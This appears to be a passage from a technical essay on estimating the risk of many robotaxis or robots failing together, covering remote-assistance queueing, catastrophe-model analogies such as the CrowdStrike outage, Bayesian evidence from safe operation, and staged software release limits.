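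The sorted totals form the loss distribution, and two numbers from it are especially useful. The first is the loss exceeded with a given yearly probability q, which is the smallest amount x such that the chance of more than x in harm in a year is at most q. In 10,000 simulated years, the loss exceeded with 1% probability is the 101st largest total, because 100 years are worse. Insurers call this the 1-in-100-year loss, although the chance of exceeding it at least once in ten years is almost 10%.

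The second number is the average loss beyond that point, here taken over the 100 worst years. This is the expected shortfall from Nagaraj and Lee's theory, applied to years instead of episodes. An operator needs both numbers because the 1-in-100-year loss is the same whether the years beyond it are slightly worse or ten times worse.

The inputs are uncertain too, so the analyst should repeat the whole procedure with other plausible values. Each set of inputs gives one curve, and together the curves form the family that Kaplan and Garrick asked for.

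### Remote assistance as a queue

The fourth step needs a model of how quickly staff can respond. Requests for remote assistance come from a fixed number of vehicles, and a car that is already waiting does not send another request, so the queue can never be longer than the fleet. This differs from a call centre, which anyone can ring.

Suppose N cars share c agents, and each answer takes s minutes. A car drives for d minutes on average, asks for help, waits w minutes for an agent and then spends s minutes getting an answer. It sends one request per d + w + s minutes, so the fleet sends

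N / (d + w + s)

requests a minute. The agents can answer at most c/s requests a minute. If the cars send fewer than that when w is zero, there is almost no queue. If they send more, the queue grows until the cars spend so much time waiting that they ask only as fast as the agents can answer. Setting the two rates equal gives

w = Ns/c − d − s.

The number of cars waiting is the rate of answers multiplied by the average wait, or (c/s)w.

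In an illustrative case, 800 cars share 70 agents who each take one minute to answer a request. Ns/c is 800/70, or about 11.4 minutes, so a queue forms if cars drive for less than about 10.4 minutes between requests. If each car makes a request after every 2.5 minutes of driving, the average wait is 11.4 − 2.5 − 1, or about 8 minutes. At any time, about 555 cars are waiting, 70 are getting an answer, and only 175 are driving.

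| Driving time between requests | Average wait | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10.4 minutes | Almost none | Almost none |
| 8 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 170 |
| 5 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 380 |
| 2.5 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 555 |

An operator might therefore see no warning in its response times until shortly before the queue forms. When the time between requests falls from 20 minutes to 10.4, the wait hardly changes. A further fall to 8 minutes pushes the average wait past the 120 seconds that count as a stoppage event in California.

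This calculation leaves out random variation, which matters most near the threshold. If driving and answering times follow exponential distributions, then at the threshold about 16 cars are waiting, for about 14 seconds each. The calculation also assumes that the queue has settled. If cars suddenly start asking once per 2.5 minutes, the number waiting takes about six minutes to reach 500.

Other simplifications could matter more. Agents may also have to serve other cities, and some may not be trained for a particular type of request. A car that stops to wait can trap other robotaxis behind it, and those may then ask for help too. But one message from the operator might answer requests from hundreds of cars at once.

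### Documented staffing

The 70 agents in this example match the figure in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, though not all vehicles are driving at once. All 70 agents would be available to 800 cars in one city only if the rest of the fleet needed no help.

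Cruise had many more staff for its size. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, which quotes CNBC, reports that Cruise had roughly one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The cars sent a request for help every four to five miles, and agents answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds. The report also quotes an estimate that assistance took up 2% to 4% of driverless time. Each agent would then have been busy 30% to 80% of the time, which leaves some room for a surge in requests, but not a fivefold one.

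The request rate is the most important missing number. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles needed remote help, and none would tell him, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Waymo's mileage gives a rough limit on ordinary demand. Its cars drove more than four million miles a week, so 70 agents who took a minute per answer could have given about one answer per 5.7 miles driven. Ordinary demand must have been below that, because Waymo told Markey that answers arrived within "a matter of seconds" on average.

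Details in the companies' letters to Markey could also improve the queue model. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless Aurora truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered its request. A simulation should count such a truck as lost service but not as a blocked lane. In a letter that Markey's office published with Interiano's, Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, and that an agent typically spends seconds on each interaction.

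If an answer took 15 seconds instead of a minute, the 800 cars could each ask every 2.5 minutes and wait only about six seconds on average. So the eight-minute wait depends heavily on the answering time, which nobody outside the company can check and which probably gets longer in unfamiliar situations.

The San Francisco blackout provides a partial check. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Even if every crossing had needed a one-minute answer, 70 available agents could have handled them all in 100 minutes. An analyst with the request log could tell whether the delays occurred because most requests came within an hour, fewer agents were available or answers took longer.

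Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it would bring in more staff or reduce the number of available robotaxis if its assistants became too busy. In the example, 70 agents could support only 245 cars if each car requested help once every 2.5 minutes of driving. The operator would have to take the other 555 off the road without leaving them in traffic.

### How harm grows when robots stop together

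The fifth step estimates the harm the stopped robots cause. The easiest method is to multiply the estimated harm from one stopped robot by the number that stop, but the result can be too high or too low.

Suppose one car that blocks an intersection delays 200 drivers. Six cars that stop at the same intersection still delay about 200 drivers, not 1,200, because the first car had already blocked it. But if the six cars block every intersection on the main routes out of a district, drivers cannot go around them, and the cars may delay far more than 1,200 drivers.

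Multiplying the cost of one robot's failure by the number of robots that fail also leaves out the wait for technicians, which makes total downtime grow roughly with the square of that number. If an operator can fix the fault remotely, multiplying may instead overstate the cost, because one corrected message can restart 800 robots for almost the same cost as restarting one.

Where a robot stops can matter more than how many stop. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a single Waymo that did not move at the scene of a shooting in Austin. A police officer contacted Waymo by scanning a code on the car, then drove it into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. If hundreds of cars had needed help at the time, the officer might have waited much longer for someone to answer.

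A simulation should therefore give emergency services a separate queue with its own staff, since delays there can be fatal. It could place the stopped robots on a street map, sample the locations of emergencies, and calculate how much longer each ambulance takes to arrive. This happened on a small scale during the blackout, when stopped cars delayed an ambulance and blocked firefighters.

The harm from a fleet failure also depends on what people can use instead. Suppose passengers in a city want 1,000 rides an hour, and human drivers could provide 250 more than they do now. If robotaxis supply 200 of the rides and all stop, human drivers can provide those rides instead. If robotaxis supply 700, 450 of the rides each hour are lost. Fleet failures can therefore become more harmful as human drivers leave the business, even if failures are no more frequent.

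The event that stops the robots may also make the alternatives unavailable. Stanford CIS recommends that emergency plans allow for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, lost communications and a population that depends on autonomous vehicles. These problems can all occur on the same day, so a simulation that drew them independently would underestimate how often the worst days occur.

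### What insurers' catastrophe models contribute

Insurers have used catastrophe models for hurricanes and earthquakes since the late 1980s, and later adapted them to cyber events. A catastrophe model has four parts, each with a counterpart in a fleet risk model.

| Part | Cyber insurance | Robot fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Event catalogue | Possible attacks and outages, each with a yearly rate | Possible power cuts, faulty releases, server outages and other shared causes |
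| Exposure | Insured companies and the software and cloud services they use | Robots, with their locations, hours, releases and servers |
| Vulnerability | The share of exposed companies that an event disrupts, and for how long | The probability that an exposed robot fails, and the time to recover it |
| Loss | Lost income and repair costs, within the terms of each policy | Blocked roads, injuries, lost service and repair costs |

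Keeping the parts separate makes the model easier to use and correct. An operator can update the exposure when it expands into a new city, or the vulnerability when it hires more technicians. Several operators could also use the same catalogue of storms and power cuts while keeping their failure records private.

A model that copies this structure still needs numbers, and the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 shows how widely cyber insurers still disagree about theirs.

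### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike makes security software that companies install on their computers. On 19 July 2024, it released an update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart properly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had been offline, but it did not repair most of those that had crashed. In many cases, a technician had to start the machine in a special mode and delete a file. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows installations were working again after about six days, and about 99% after ten. Recovery from a bad robot release could follow the same course, because an operator can't remotely restore the old software on robots that can no longer connect to its servers.

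Companies with the same fault recovered at very different speeds. Delta Air Lines cancelled flights for five days and estimated its losses at about $500 million. It recovered more slowly than other American airlines, partly because it had trouble with the system that assigns its crews. An analyst who knew only how many of each airline's computers had crashed would not have predicted this difference.

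Parametrix, a company that models outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, $5.4 billion (Claims Journal, 2024). Insurers would pay for much less, and the table compares four early estimates of their losses. The first three come from Insurance Journal's *Guy Carpenter* (2024). The fourth, by the cyber insurer Coalition, comes from Zywave's *Modelers predict insured losses of $400M to $1.5B for CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

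| Source of the estimate | Insured loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker | $300 million to $1 billion | The cyber insurance industry |
| CyberCube, a cyber risk modeller | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Standalone cyber policies worldwide |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft |
| Coalition | Up to $960 million | The US cyber insurance market |

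The highest figure is five times the lowest, partly because, as Reinsurance News points out, the estimates differ greatly in scope. But the top of Guy Carpenter's range alone is more than three times the bottom, and all four estimates came after the event, when everyone knew what had failed. A forecast would also have had to estimate the chance and size of the failure.

Policy terms explain some of the remaining uncertainty. Cyber policies typically do not cover the first 4 to 12 hours of an interruption. If a company loses $1 million an hour for ten hours, a policy with a four-hour waiting period covers $6 million, while one with a 12-hour waiting period covers nothing. According to Artemis, a publication on insurance finance, insurers customise these terms so much that industry-wide estimates are very difficult. An insurer of robot fleets would have the same problem, because a small error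 in the predicted recovery time could change whether it expects to pay at all.

Catastrophe models also estimate how often a loss of a given size will occur. CyberCube thought the CrowdStrike outage could be the largest single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance. According to Beinsure, its model estimated that a loss of that size would occur every two to six years. If such losses had happened every six years on average throughout those 20 years, the chance of seeing no more than one would have been about 15%. If they had happened every two years on average, the chance would have been about 1 in 2,000.

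This does not prove the model wrong. The cyber insurance market has grown so much that the same outage would have cost insurers far less 20 years ago. The model describes today's market, for which there are only a few years of data. At the other end of its range, it estimates a 1-in-200-year loss of up to 234% of yearly premiums, or about $35 billion. No cyber event has come close to that, so nobody can check the estimate against experience.

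Robot fleets are growing quickly, so an analyst using past failures should estimate the losses each one would cause in the current fleet, rather than use the original losses unchanged.

### Attackers choose the time and target

A simulation can draw the time of an accident at random. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update this way, as a common shock whose timing does not depend on the fleet. In their model of a deliberate attack, the attacker chooses the time.

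Suppose stopping a whole fleet does one unit of harm in an ordinary hour and 20 during an emergency, and that emergencies take up 1% of the year. An accident at a random time would do 1.19 units of harm on average, while an attacker who waits for an emergency would do 20, about 17 times as much. The simulation should therefore search for the most harmful time and target within an attacker's abilities.

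The frequency of attacks can also depend on the size of the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee show that a larger fleet is a more attractive target if the attacker's reward grows with the number of agents but the cost of the attack does not. In that case, ten years without an attack on 500 robots would be little evidence about the risk to 20,000.

Some attacks may spread from robot to robot. In 2025, security researchers reported a flaw in several models from Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots. An attacker could take control of one robot over a short-range wireless connection, and that robot could then infect others nearby. A common shock is a poor model for this kind of attack. The branching ratio would depend on how many vulnerable robots come within range before someone intervenes, so it could be high in a warehouse and close to zero for robots in separate houses. The researchers'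 findings show that the attack is possible, but not how often anyone would attempt it.

Analysts can include attacks in the loss distribution by asking experts to estimate their yearly frequency, but the result then depends on which experts they ask. An attack that stops the whole fleet may have little effect on the 1-in-100-year loss if experts give it a yearly probability of 0.2%, but it may determine that loss if they give it 2%. Failure logs can't be used to determine which estimate is right.

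Scenario analysis does not require a guess at the attack's probability. As in a stress test, the analyst assumes that the attack has happened and calculates the harm. The result can still support a decision. If a defence costs $200,000 a year and would prevent a $50 million loss, it pays for itself when the yearly probability of the attack is above 0.4%. The operator only has to judge whether the probability is above that value.

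Losses from attacks are better shown next to the main curve than included in it. In a combined curve, readers could not tell how much came from field data and how much from a guess about attackers.

### A small complete simulation

The following model covers 800 robotaxis in one city. It measures harm in car-hours, where one car-hour is one car blocking a lane for one hour. All the inputs are invented.

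| Shared cause | Events a year | What happens | Harm per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | 0.2 | Cars ask for help once per 2.5 minutes of driving, and 555 are waiting at a time until the operator withdraws the service after an hour | 555 car-hours |
| Server outage | 0.1 | All 800 cars stop for half an hour | 400 car-hours |
| Faulty release | 0.0052 | All 800 cars stop, and ten technicians restart them by hand in ten minutes each | 5,400 car-hours |

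The simulation bases the rate of faulty releases on 26 releases a year, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of stopping the fleet. It assumes that events occur independently. The blackout figure excludes the minute an agent takes to handle each request.

A computer would randomly draw how many times each event happens in each simulated year and add up the harm. This model is small enough that an analyst can also calculate the values that a long simulation would approach. The average harm is about 180 car-hours a year. Each year has a 1% chance of harm above 1,110 car-hours, which is the harm from two blackouts in one year. The average harm in the worst 1% of years is about 3,600 car-hours.

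The 1-in-100-year loss does not reflect faulty releases, because one stops the fleet in only about one year in 190. Faulty releases cause only 16% of the harm in an average year, compared with 62% for blackouts, but they cause 78% in the worst 1% of years. An operator that planned for the average year would spend its money on blackouts and be unprepared for a faulty release, the worst event in the model.

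A simulation of 10,000 years would give a noisy answer. About 52 of those years, give or take seven, would include a faulty release, and that variation alone would move the average of the worst 100 years by about 300 car-hours in either direction. Simulating a million years reduces the error to about 30 car-hours.

The inputs affect the results much more than this noise does. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their original values.

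| Uncertain input | Range | Average year, in car-hours | Average of the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a release stops the fleet | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 | 150 to 430 | 1,500 to 6,700 |
| Time to restart a car by hand | 5 to 20 minutes | 165 to 210 | 2,200 to 6,400 |
| Time before the operator withdraws the service in a blackout | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 125 to 290 | 3,300 to 4,200 |
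| Blackouts a year | 0.1 to 0.4 | 125 to 290 | 3,400 to 3,800 |
| Time for an agent to answer | 15 seconds to 2 minutes | 75 to 200 | 3,200 to 3,700 |

The chance of a faulty release affects both results more than any other input does. It also has by far the widest range, because a failure log can't narrow it much.

The restart time has almost as large an effect on the worst years, although its range covers only a factor of four. The answering time, which strongly affected the queue, hardly affects the worst years, because a blackout does much less harm than a faulty release even when the agents are slow. This ranking applies only to these inputs. In a city with frequent blackouts and a fleet that the operator could restart remotely, the answering time might matter most.

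Inputs can also be wrong together. The average of the worst 1% of years is about 1,400 car-hours with the lowest values for both the chance of a faulty release and the restart time, and about 12,800 with the highest values for both. The operator could measure the restart time in an afternoon, with a few technicians and some cars in a car park, but simulating more years would not make the chance of a faulty release any less uncertain.

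## Testing the model and using it to limit new releases

More driving does little to narrow the estimated chance of a faulty release, even though people usually judge robotaxis by their miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a standard calculation for fatal crashes. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. That would take 69 weeks at four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026.

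A company that updates its software every two weeks would install 34 releases in that time. If none of them stopped the fleet, the probability that the next one will could still be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. A fleet twice as large would cover the same distance in half the time, with only 17 releases, so this upper limit would rise to 16%. The same number of miles can therefore be weaker evidence about common shocks when it comes from a larger fleet.

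### Counting independent occasions

Evidence about a common shock depends on the number of independent occasions on which it could have happened. If n comparable releases have caused no fleet-wide failure, the 95% upper limit on the probability per release, q, is the solution of

(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

For 50 releases, q is 5.8%, or about 6%. At 26 releases a year, that would allow three fleet-wide failures every two years.

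Other shocks need different units. An occasion might be a year on one electricity grid for a power cut, or a day in one city for a storm. A fleet in ten cities collects 3,650 city-days a year, but they are not all independent, because a single three-day storm over four neighbouring cities takes up 12 of them.

Old releases are useful evidence about a new one if engineers made similar changes, tested them in the same way and installed them on a similar fleet. The old releases must also have had a chance to fail. If only ten of the 50 were in use during heavy rain, only those ten provide evidence about defects that rain triggers, and the upper limit for such a defect is 26%.

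An analyst can give old evidence partial weight. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones.

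That result applies to a change of season with the same software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work and omit the proof from their short paper. If the same discount applied to releases, 50 old releases would count as six, and the upper limit would be 39%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines new evidence with a prior, which describes what an assessor believed beforehand. A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief, such as an 80% chance that the probability of a fleet-wide fault is at most 1 in 1,000 per release. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

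Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and let b be the higher limit that the assessor wants to establish. If n releases have caused no failure, the least favourable prior puts a probability of θ on exactly ε and the rest just above b. The confidence that the failure probability is no more than b is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

With θ at 0.8, ε at 0.001 and b at 0.02, 50 releases without a fault give 91% confidence that the probability of a fault is at most 2% per release. Reaching 95% confidence takes 82 releases, compared with 149 under the standard calculation without a prior.

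The saving comes entirely from the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who started with 50% confidence would have 72% after 50 releases. Similarly, Bishop and colleagues report that the 275 million miles could fall to 69 million, but only if the assessor was already 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than the target. For a fleet, this confidence would have to come from tests, design reviews and the record of similar systems.

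The method is conservative about the prior, but the formula still assumes that failures are independent and that the failure probability stays the same.

### Using safe operation to justify a larger fleet

Companies commonly start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how much further operation a safe record can support.

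The assessor first estimates P, the probability that the vehicles have no design fault that could cause a mishap. If they do have one, let x be the probability that they would have got through all their past operation without a mishap. The probability that they will also get through k times as much operation in the future is

[P + (1 − P)x^(k + 1)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. The worst case is a fault of intermediate frequency, because a very common fault would probably have appeared already and a very rare one would probably stay hidden. With P at 0.92 and k at 5, the worst x is about 0.69, and the result is 95%. A safe record would therefore support five times as much further operation, with 95% confidence that no mishap will occur.

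For a fleet of constant size, one safe year supports another five years of operation. If the fleet has been growing at a steady rate from zero and keeps doing so, one safe year supports only about another year and a half, because the larger fleet uses up the supported amount of operation faster. In another example, the company starts building vehicles four times as fast after five years, and the supported period immediately falls from 7.2 years to 4.5. It recovers by the eighth year if there are still no mishaps.

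By this reasoning, a year of safe operation with 4,000 cars would support a year with 20,000, which is the expansion Waymo has planned. But the result depends on several assumptions:

- The vehicles and the way people use them do not change.
- Future trips are like past trips, so a summer of driving does not count as evidence about winter.
- Mishaps on different trips are independent and equally likely.
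- No mishap has happened so far. A single one would show that the vehicles do have a fault, and all the confidence would disappear.

Bishop and colleagues think these assumptions could hold for a crane in a factory or a truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, they recommend the method only for the early period, partly because companies update the software so often.

Growth can also create a shared cause of failure that the smaller fleet did not have. In the earlier queue example, 70 remote assistants could support 245 cars during a blackout. A fleet of 200 cars could operate through every blackout without trouble, and its record would seem to justify expanding to 1,000. In the next blackout after the expansion, about 755 cars would be waiting for help at any time.

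### When failures are correlated

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much weaker a perfect record becomes when failures cluster. In their model, x is the probability that a test fails, and λ is the probability that one failure is followed by another. The probability of n successes in a row is

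(1 − x)[1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

If failures are independent, λ equals x, and a system that fails 1% of tests has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 in a row. If λ is 0.9, the chance is 36%. If λ is 1, it is 99%, the same as for a single test, so the other 999 tests add no information.

Successful tests can even reduce an assessor's confidence. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, this eventually happens if the assessor isn't confident enough before testing begins. In an extreme example, an assessor is 80% sure that a system has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each test. The assessor gives the other 20% to the possibility that the system has a 99% chance of passing every test and a 1% chance of failing every test. A run of 10,000 passes has a 37% chance of happening in the first case and a 99% chance in the second,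 so it should lower the assessor's confidence in the first from 80% to 60%.

Both papers study successive tests of one system, but the same problem arises when many robots work at once. For example, operating a thousand robots on one dry day provides almost no evidence about how they perform in rain, even though it provides a lot about how they perform on dry days.

Vague failure records can make an assessor dangerously optimistic, even one who tries to use them cautiously. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds this problem with software that decides whether a car's safety system should intervene. The software can intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should, and the problem arises when the records show only that a failure occurred, not which kind. Fleet logs have a similar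 weakness if they record that a car stopped but not whether it needed to.

### Changing road conditions

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) criticises models that apply the same accident rate to every mile, including those based on conservative Bayesian inference. A company could collect many safe miles on quiet motorways and learn little about how safely its vehicles drive on city streets in the rain.

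His own method has three steps:

1. Divide driving into conditions, such as types of road and weather, and estimate the share of miles in each.
2. Estimate a separate accident rate for each condition.
3. Multiply each rate by its share of the miles, and add the results. The shares and the rates are both uncertain, so the total is a probability distribution.

After more driving, the assessor updates the shares using the miles in each condition, and the rates using both miles and accidents.

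In one invented example, five cars drive 500 miles without an accident, yet the estimated average rate rises from 2.3 to 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles. The estimated rate for the most dangerous condition falls, but that condition's estimated share of driving rises from 10% to 23% because the cars drove so many of the 500 miles in it. The probability that the overall rate is at most 1 per 1,000 miles falls from 2.8% to 2.3%. With a single-rate model, that probability rises to 5.4%, and with conservative Bayesian inference it stays at 2.8%.

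The criticism is sound, but the example depends on using the 500 miles to predict where the cars will drive in future. If the company had chosen difficult roads on purpose and expected the original mix in service, the estimated average rate would fall to about 2.0. An operator should therefore keep the mix of conditions in its tests separate from the mix it expects in service. It can measure the mix in service from driving logs. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) used recorded human driving to estimate how often cars move between eight driving states, such as braking at speed in an intersection.

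Popov also found that conservative Bayesian inference reacts very strongly to accidents. With two accidents in the 500 miles, it reduced the probability of meeting the target to about one in 750,000, compared with 2.2% under his method.

*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) extends the method to fleets. The company pools miles and accidents from all its cars to estimate the accident rate in each condition. Each car then combines these rates with its own mix of conditions, so the company could warn or stop only the cars that face too much risk. Popov's examples use invented numbers because the accident databases he checked from the US, the UK and Germany were not detailed enough.

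His method estimates accidents per mile and assumes that miles are independent. If 100 cars each drive ten miles in the same storm, it counts 1,000 miles of rain. A fleet risk model could keep his separate conditions but also count storms and record how many cars failed in each one.

### Tests that do not wait for a disaster

Large failures are too rare for an operator to test a fleet risk model against them quickly, but the model also makes many smaller predictions that the operator can check within months.

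Small clusters are the easiest to check. The model might predict 12 occasions in a quarter when at least five robots stop within ten minutes. If the operator counts 25, the model is probably wrong, because if it were right, a count that high would occur only about once in 1,500 quarters. The operator should make the same comparison for clusters of ten, 20 and 40 robots. A model can predict small clusters well and still be wrong about large ones, especially if the two sizes have different causes.

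In back-testing, the analyst uses the model to predict the effects of past outages. For the San Francisco blackout, the inputs would be the time and area of the power cut and what Waymo could have known that morning, such as the number of cars and staff and the software in use. The analyst would then compare the predicted stops, retrievals and delays with what happened. The analyst must fit the model without any data from the outage being predicted, and should also test it on outages in which few robots stopped.

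Back-testing of this kind checks the predicted size of a failure but not how often power cuts happen. It also needs several outages. If the model's 90% ranges are accurate, there is only a 1.3% chance that four or more of ten outcomes will fall outside them. But if the ranges contain the outcome only 70% of the time, there is still a 38% chance that they will contain at least eight of the ten.

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose, usually in a simulator or on a closed site. Engineers can delay messages from the server, load a wrong map or switch off the traffic lights, then count how many robots fail. Several small trials on different days are better than one big trial. If the share of robots that fail averages 10% but varies between events as in the earlier beta distribution, one trial with 100 robots would estimate that average with a typical error of about nine percentage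 points. Five trials with 20 robots each would reduce the error to about five points.

In a disconnection drill, the operator cuts the connection to a group of real robots at a quiet time and place. The operator can then check whether the robots move out of the way, how long they take to reconnect, and whether staff can restore the old software. Even after 20 successes in 20 attempts, the probability that the procedure will fail next time could still be as high as 14%.

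None of these tests gives the probability of a shock that has never occurred, so the operator may have to ask experts to estimate it. Each expert should answer alone at first and give a range as well as a best estimate. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts also answer questions to which the analyst knows the answers, and the analyst gives more weight to those who do better on them. If the experts' estimates for a faulty release range from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000, the analyst should run the model with both values, because an average would hide the disagreement.

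The operator should decide before each test what result would count against the model. Otherwise, they will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

| Test | Part of the model it checks | Example of a result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small clusters | Failure correlation | 25 clusters in a quarter when the model predicted 12 |
| Back-testing | Size and duration of failures | Four or more of ten outcomes outside the 90% ranges |
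| Fault injection | Probability that an exposed robot fails | Half the robots fail in most trials when the model predicted 10% |
| Disconnection drill | Barriers and recovery | Two failures to restore the old software in 20 drills when the model assumed 1% |
| Expert judgement | Rates of shocks nobody has seen | Four or more of ten known answers outside the experts' 90% ranges |

After a bad result, the analyst should change the part that failed and test the model again on new data. Adjusting the model until it matches the same ten outages would prove very little.

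### What a trial on 50 robots can find

How much protection an operator gets from installing a release on a few robots first depends on the defect.

Suppose a release has a defect that causes a failure once per 10,000 robot-hours, and the failures are independent. A trial on 50 robots for 72 hours gives 3,600 robot-hours, or 0.36 expected failures. The probability of seeing at least one is

1 − exp(−0.36) = 30%.

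The trial would therefore miss the defect 70% of the time. If the operator then installed the release on 4,000 robots that each worked 20 hours a day, it should expect eight failures a day.

The operator needs about 30,000 robot-hours to have a 95% chance of seeing the defect. Fifty robots running continuously would collect them in 25 days. Adding a second stage is quicker.

| Stage | Robots | Hours in this stage | Total robot-hours so far | Probability that the defect has appeared |
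|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 | 3,600 | 30% |
| 2 | 400 | 72 | 32,400 | 96% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 72 | 176,400 | Practically 100% |

The operator also has to recognize that the new release caused the failure, which is easy if the failure is unlike any other. If it looks like an ordinary breakdown of the kind that happens once per 20,000 robot-hours, the operator has to judge from the total number of failures. By the end of the second stage, it should expect 1.6 failures from a sound release and 4.9 from the defective one. Halting at four failures would catch the defective release 71% of the time and wrongly stop a sound one 8% of the time.

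The calculation does not work for a defect that only a blackout can trigger. At the earlier simulation's rate of 0.2 blackouts a year, the chance of a blackout during a three-day trial is about 1 in 600. Testing 4,000 robots in the same city would not raise that chance, because the same blackouts would affect them all. The operator would need 15 years to have a 95% chance of seeing a blackout. By then the defect could have passed through hundreds of releases and be present in every robot.

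Fault injection is much faster for this kind of defect. If a robot with the defect fails at half of all dark intersections, five independent simulated crossings would have a 97% chance of revealing it. But engineers have to think of simulating a blackout, and the simulator has to reproduce what makes the robot fail.

Some defects appear only after a robot has run for a long time. If a program slowly fills a robot's memory and stops it after 100 hours, a 72-hour trial will miss the defect however many robots take part. If the operator then updates the whole fleet at once, the robots will all stop at about the same time. Running a few robots for longer than the others could reveal the defect, and restarting every robot daily would keep its memory from filling.

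### From estimates to decisions

The number of robots that receive an unproven release should depend on how many the operator can restart. Ten technicians who need ten minutes per robot can restart 60 an hour. If the operator wants every robot moving again within two hours, the release should go to no more than 120 robots that the technicians can reach. A defect that stopped all 120 would cause about 120 robot-hours of downtime, compared with 5,400 if it stopped 800.

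This limit works only if the defect appears during the stage. For defects with a rare trigger, the operator could require a release to pass tests in simulated blackouts, floods and network failures before it goes beyond the first stage. The operator could also keep some robots on the previous release, which gives some of the protection of a mixed fleet.

An operator can also use the model to decide how much spare response capacity to pay for. Suppose a contractor will provide ten extra technicians in an emergency for $50,000 a year. In the simulated fleet of 800 cars, they would halve the time needed to restart every car and save about 2,700 car-hours. If each car-hour of blocked road costs $500, the saving is worth about $1.35 million per fleet-wide stop. The contract pays for itself if such a stop happens more than about once in 27 years, or once in 700 releases.

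The experts' range of 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000 includes 1 in 700, so their estimates do not settle the decision. Fifty releases without a fault do not settle it either. The operator could look for evidence that the probability is well above or below 1 in 700, or buy the contract without that evidence because the possible loss is much larger than the price.

Halting should be automatic where possible, since staff may hesitate to stop a release over two or three failures. A useful rule is to halt if two robots on the new release fail within an hour of each other. In the second stage, with 400 robots and the ordinary breakdown rate, this would happen by chance in only about 3% of trials. A second rule, based on the total number of failures, can catch defects that cause scattered failures.

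The operator needs a separate rule for halting the service. If a blackout causes more requests than remote assistants can answer, restoring the old software will not help. The operator should stop accepting new trips and move cars out of traffic before the assistants fall behind, because the queue grows quickly after that.

### Whether a weak estimate is worse than none

A serious objection is that a risk estimate based on little evidence can give false confidence. Managers may remember that the estimated yearly risk was 0.5% and forget that the true risk could be 5%. A company could also choose favourable assumptions and use the result to justify a larger fleet.

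The mathematics partly supports this objection. Under Bishop and colleagues' method, an assessor can be 95% sure that a system will operate safely for 100 times as long as its past record only if they were about 95% sure that it had no fault before seeing the record. The final confidence therefore comes almost entirely from the assessor's original opinion.

An operator that refuses to estimate the risk still makes decisions that assume some level of it. If it rejects the $50,000 contract, for example, it is acting as if a fleet-wide stop were rarer than once in 700 releases. An explicit estimate at least lets other people challenge that assumption.

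A stress test is better for checking whether an operator could recover 800 cars, because it doesn't require estimating the probability of a fault nobody has seen. But someone has to choose which disasters to test, and the test cannot show whether it is better to spend money guarding against blackouts or against faulty releases.

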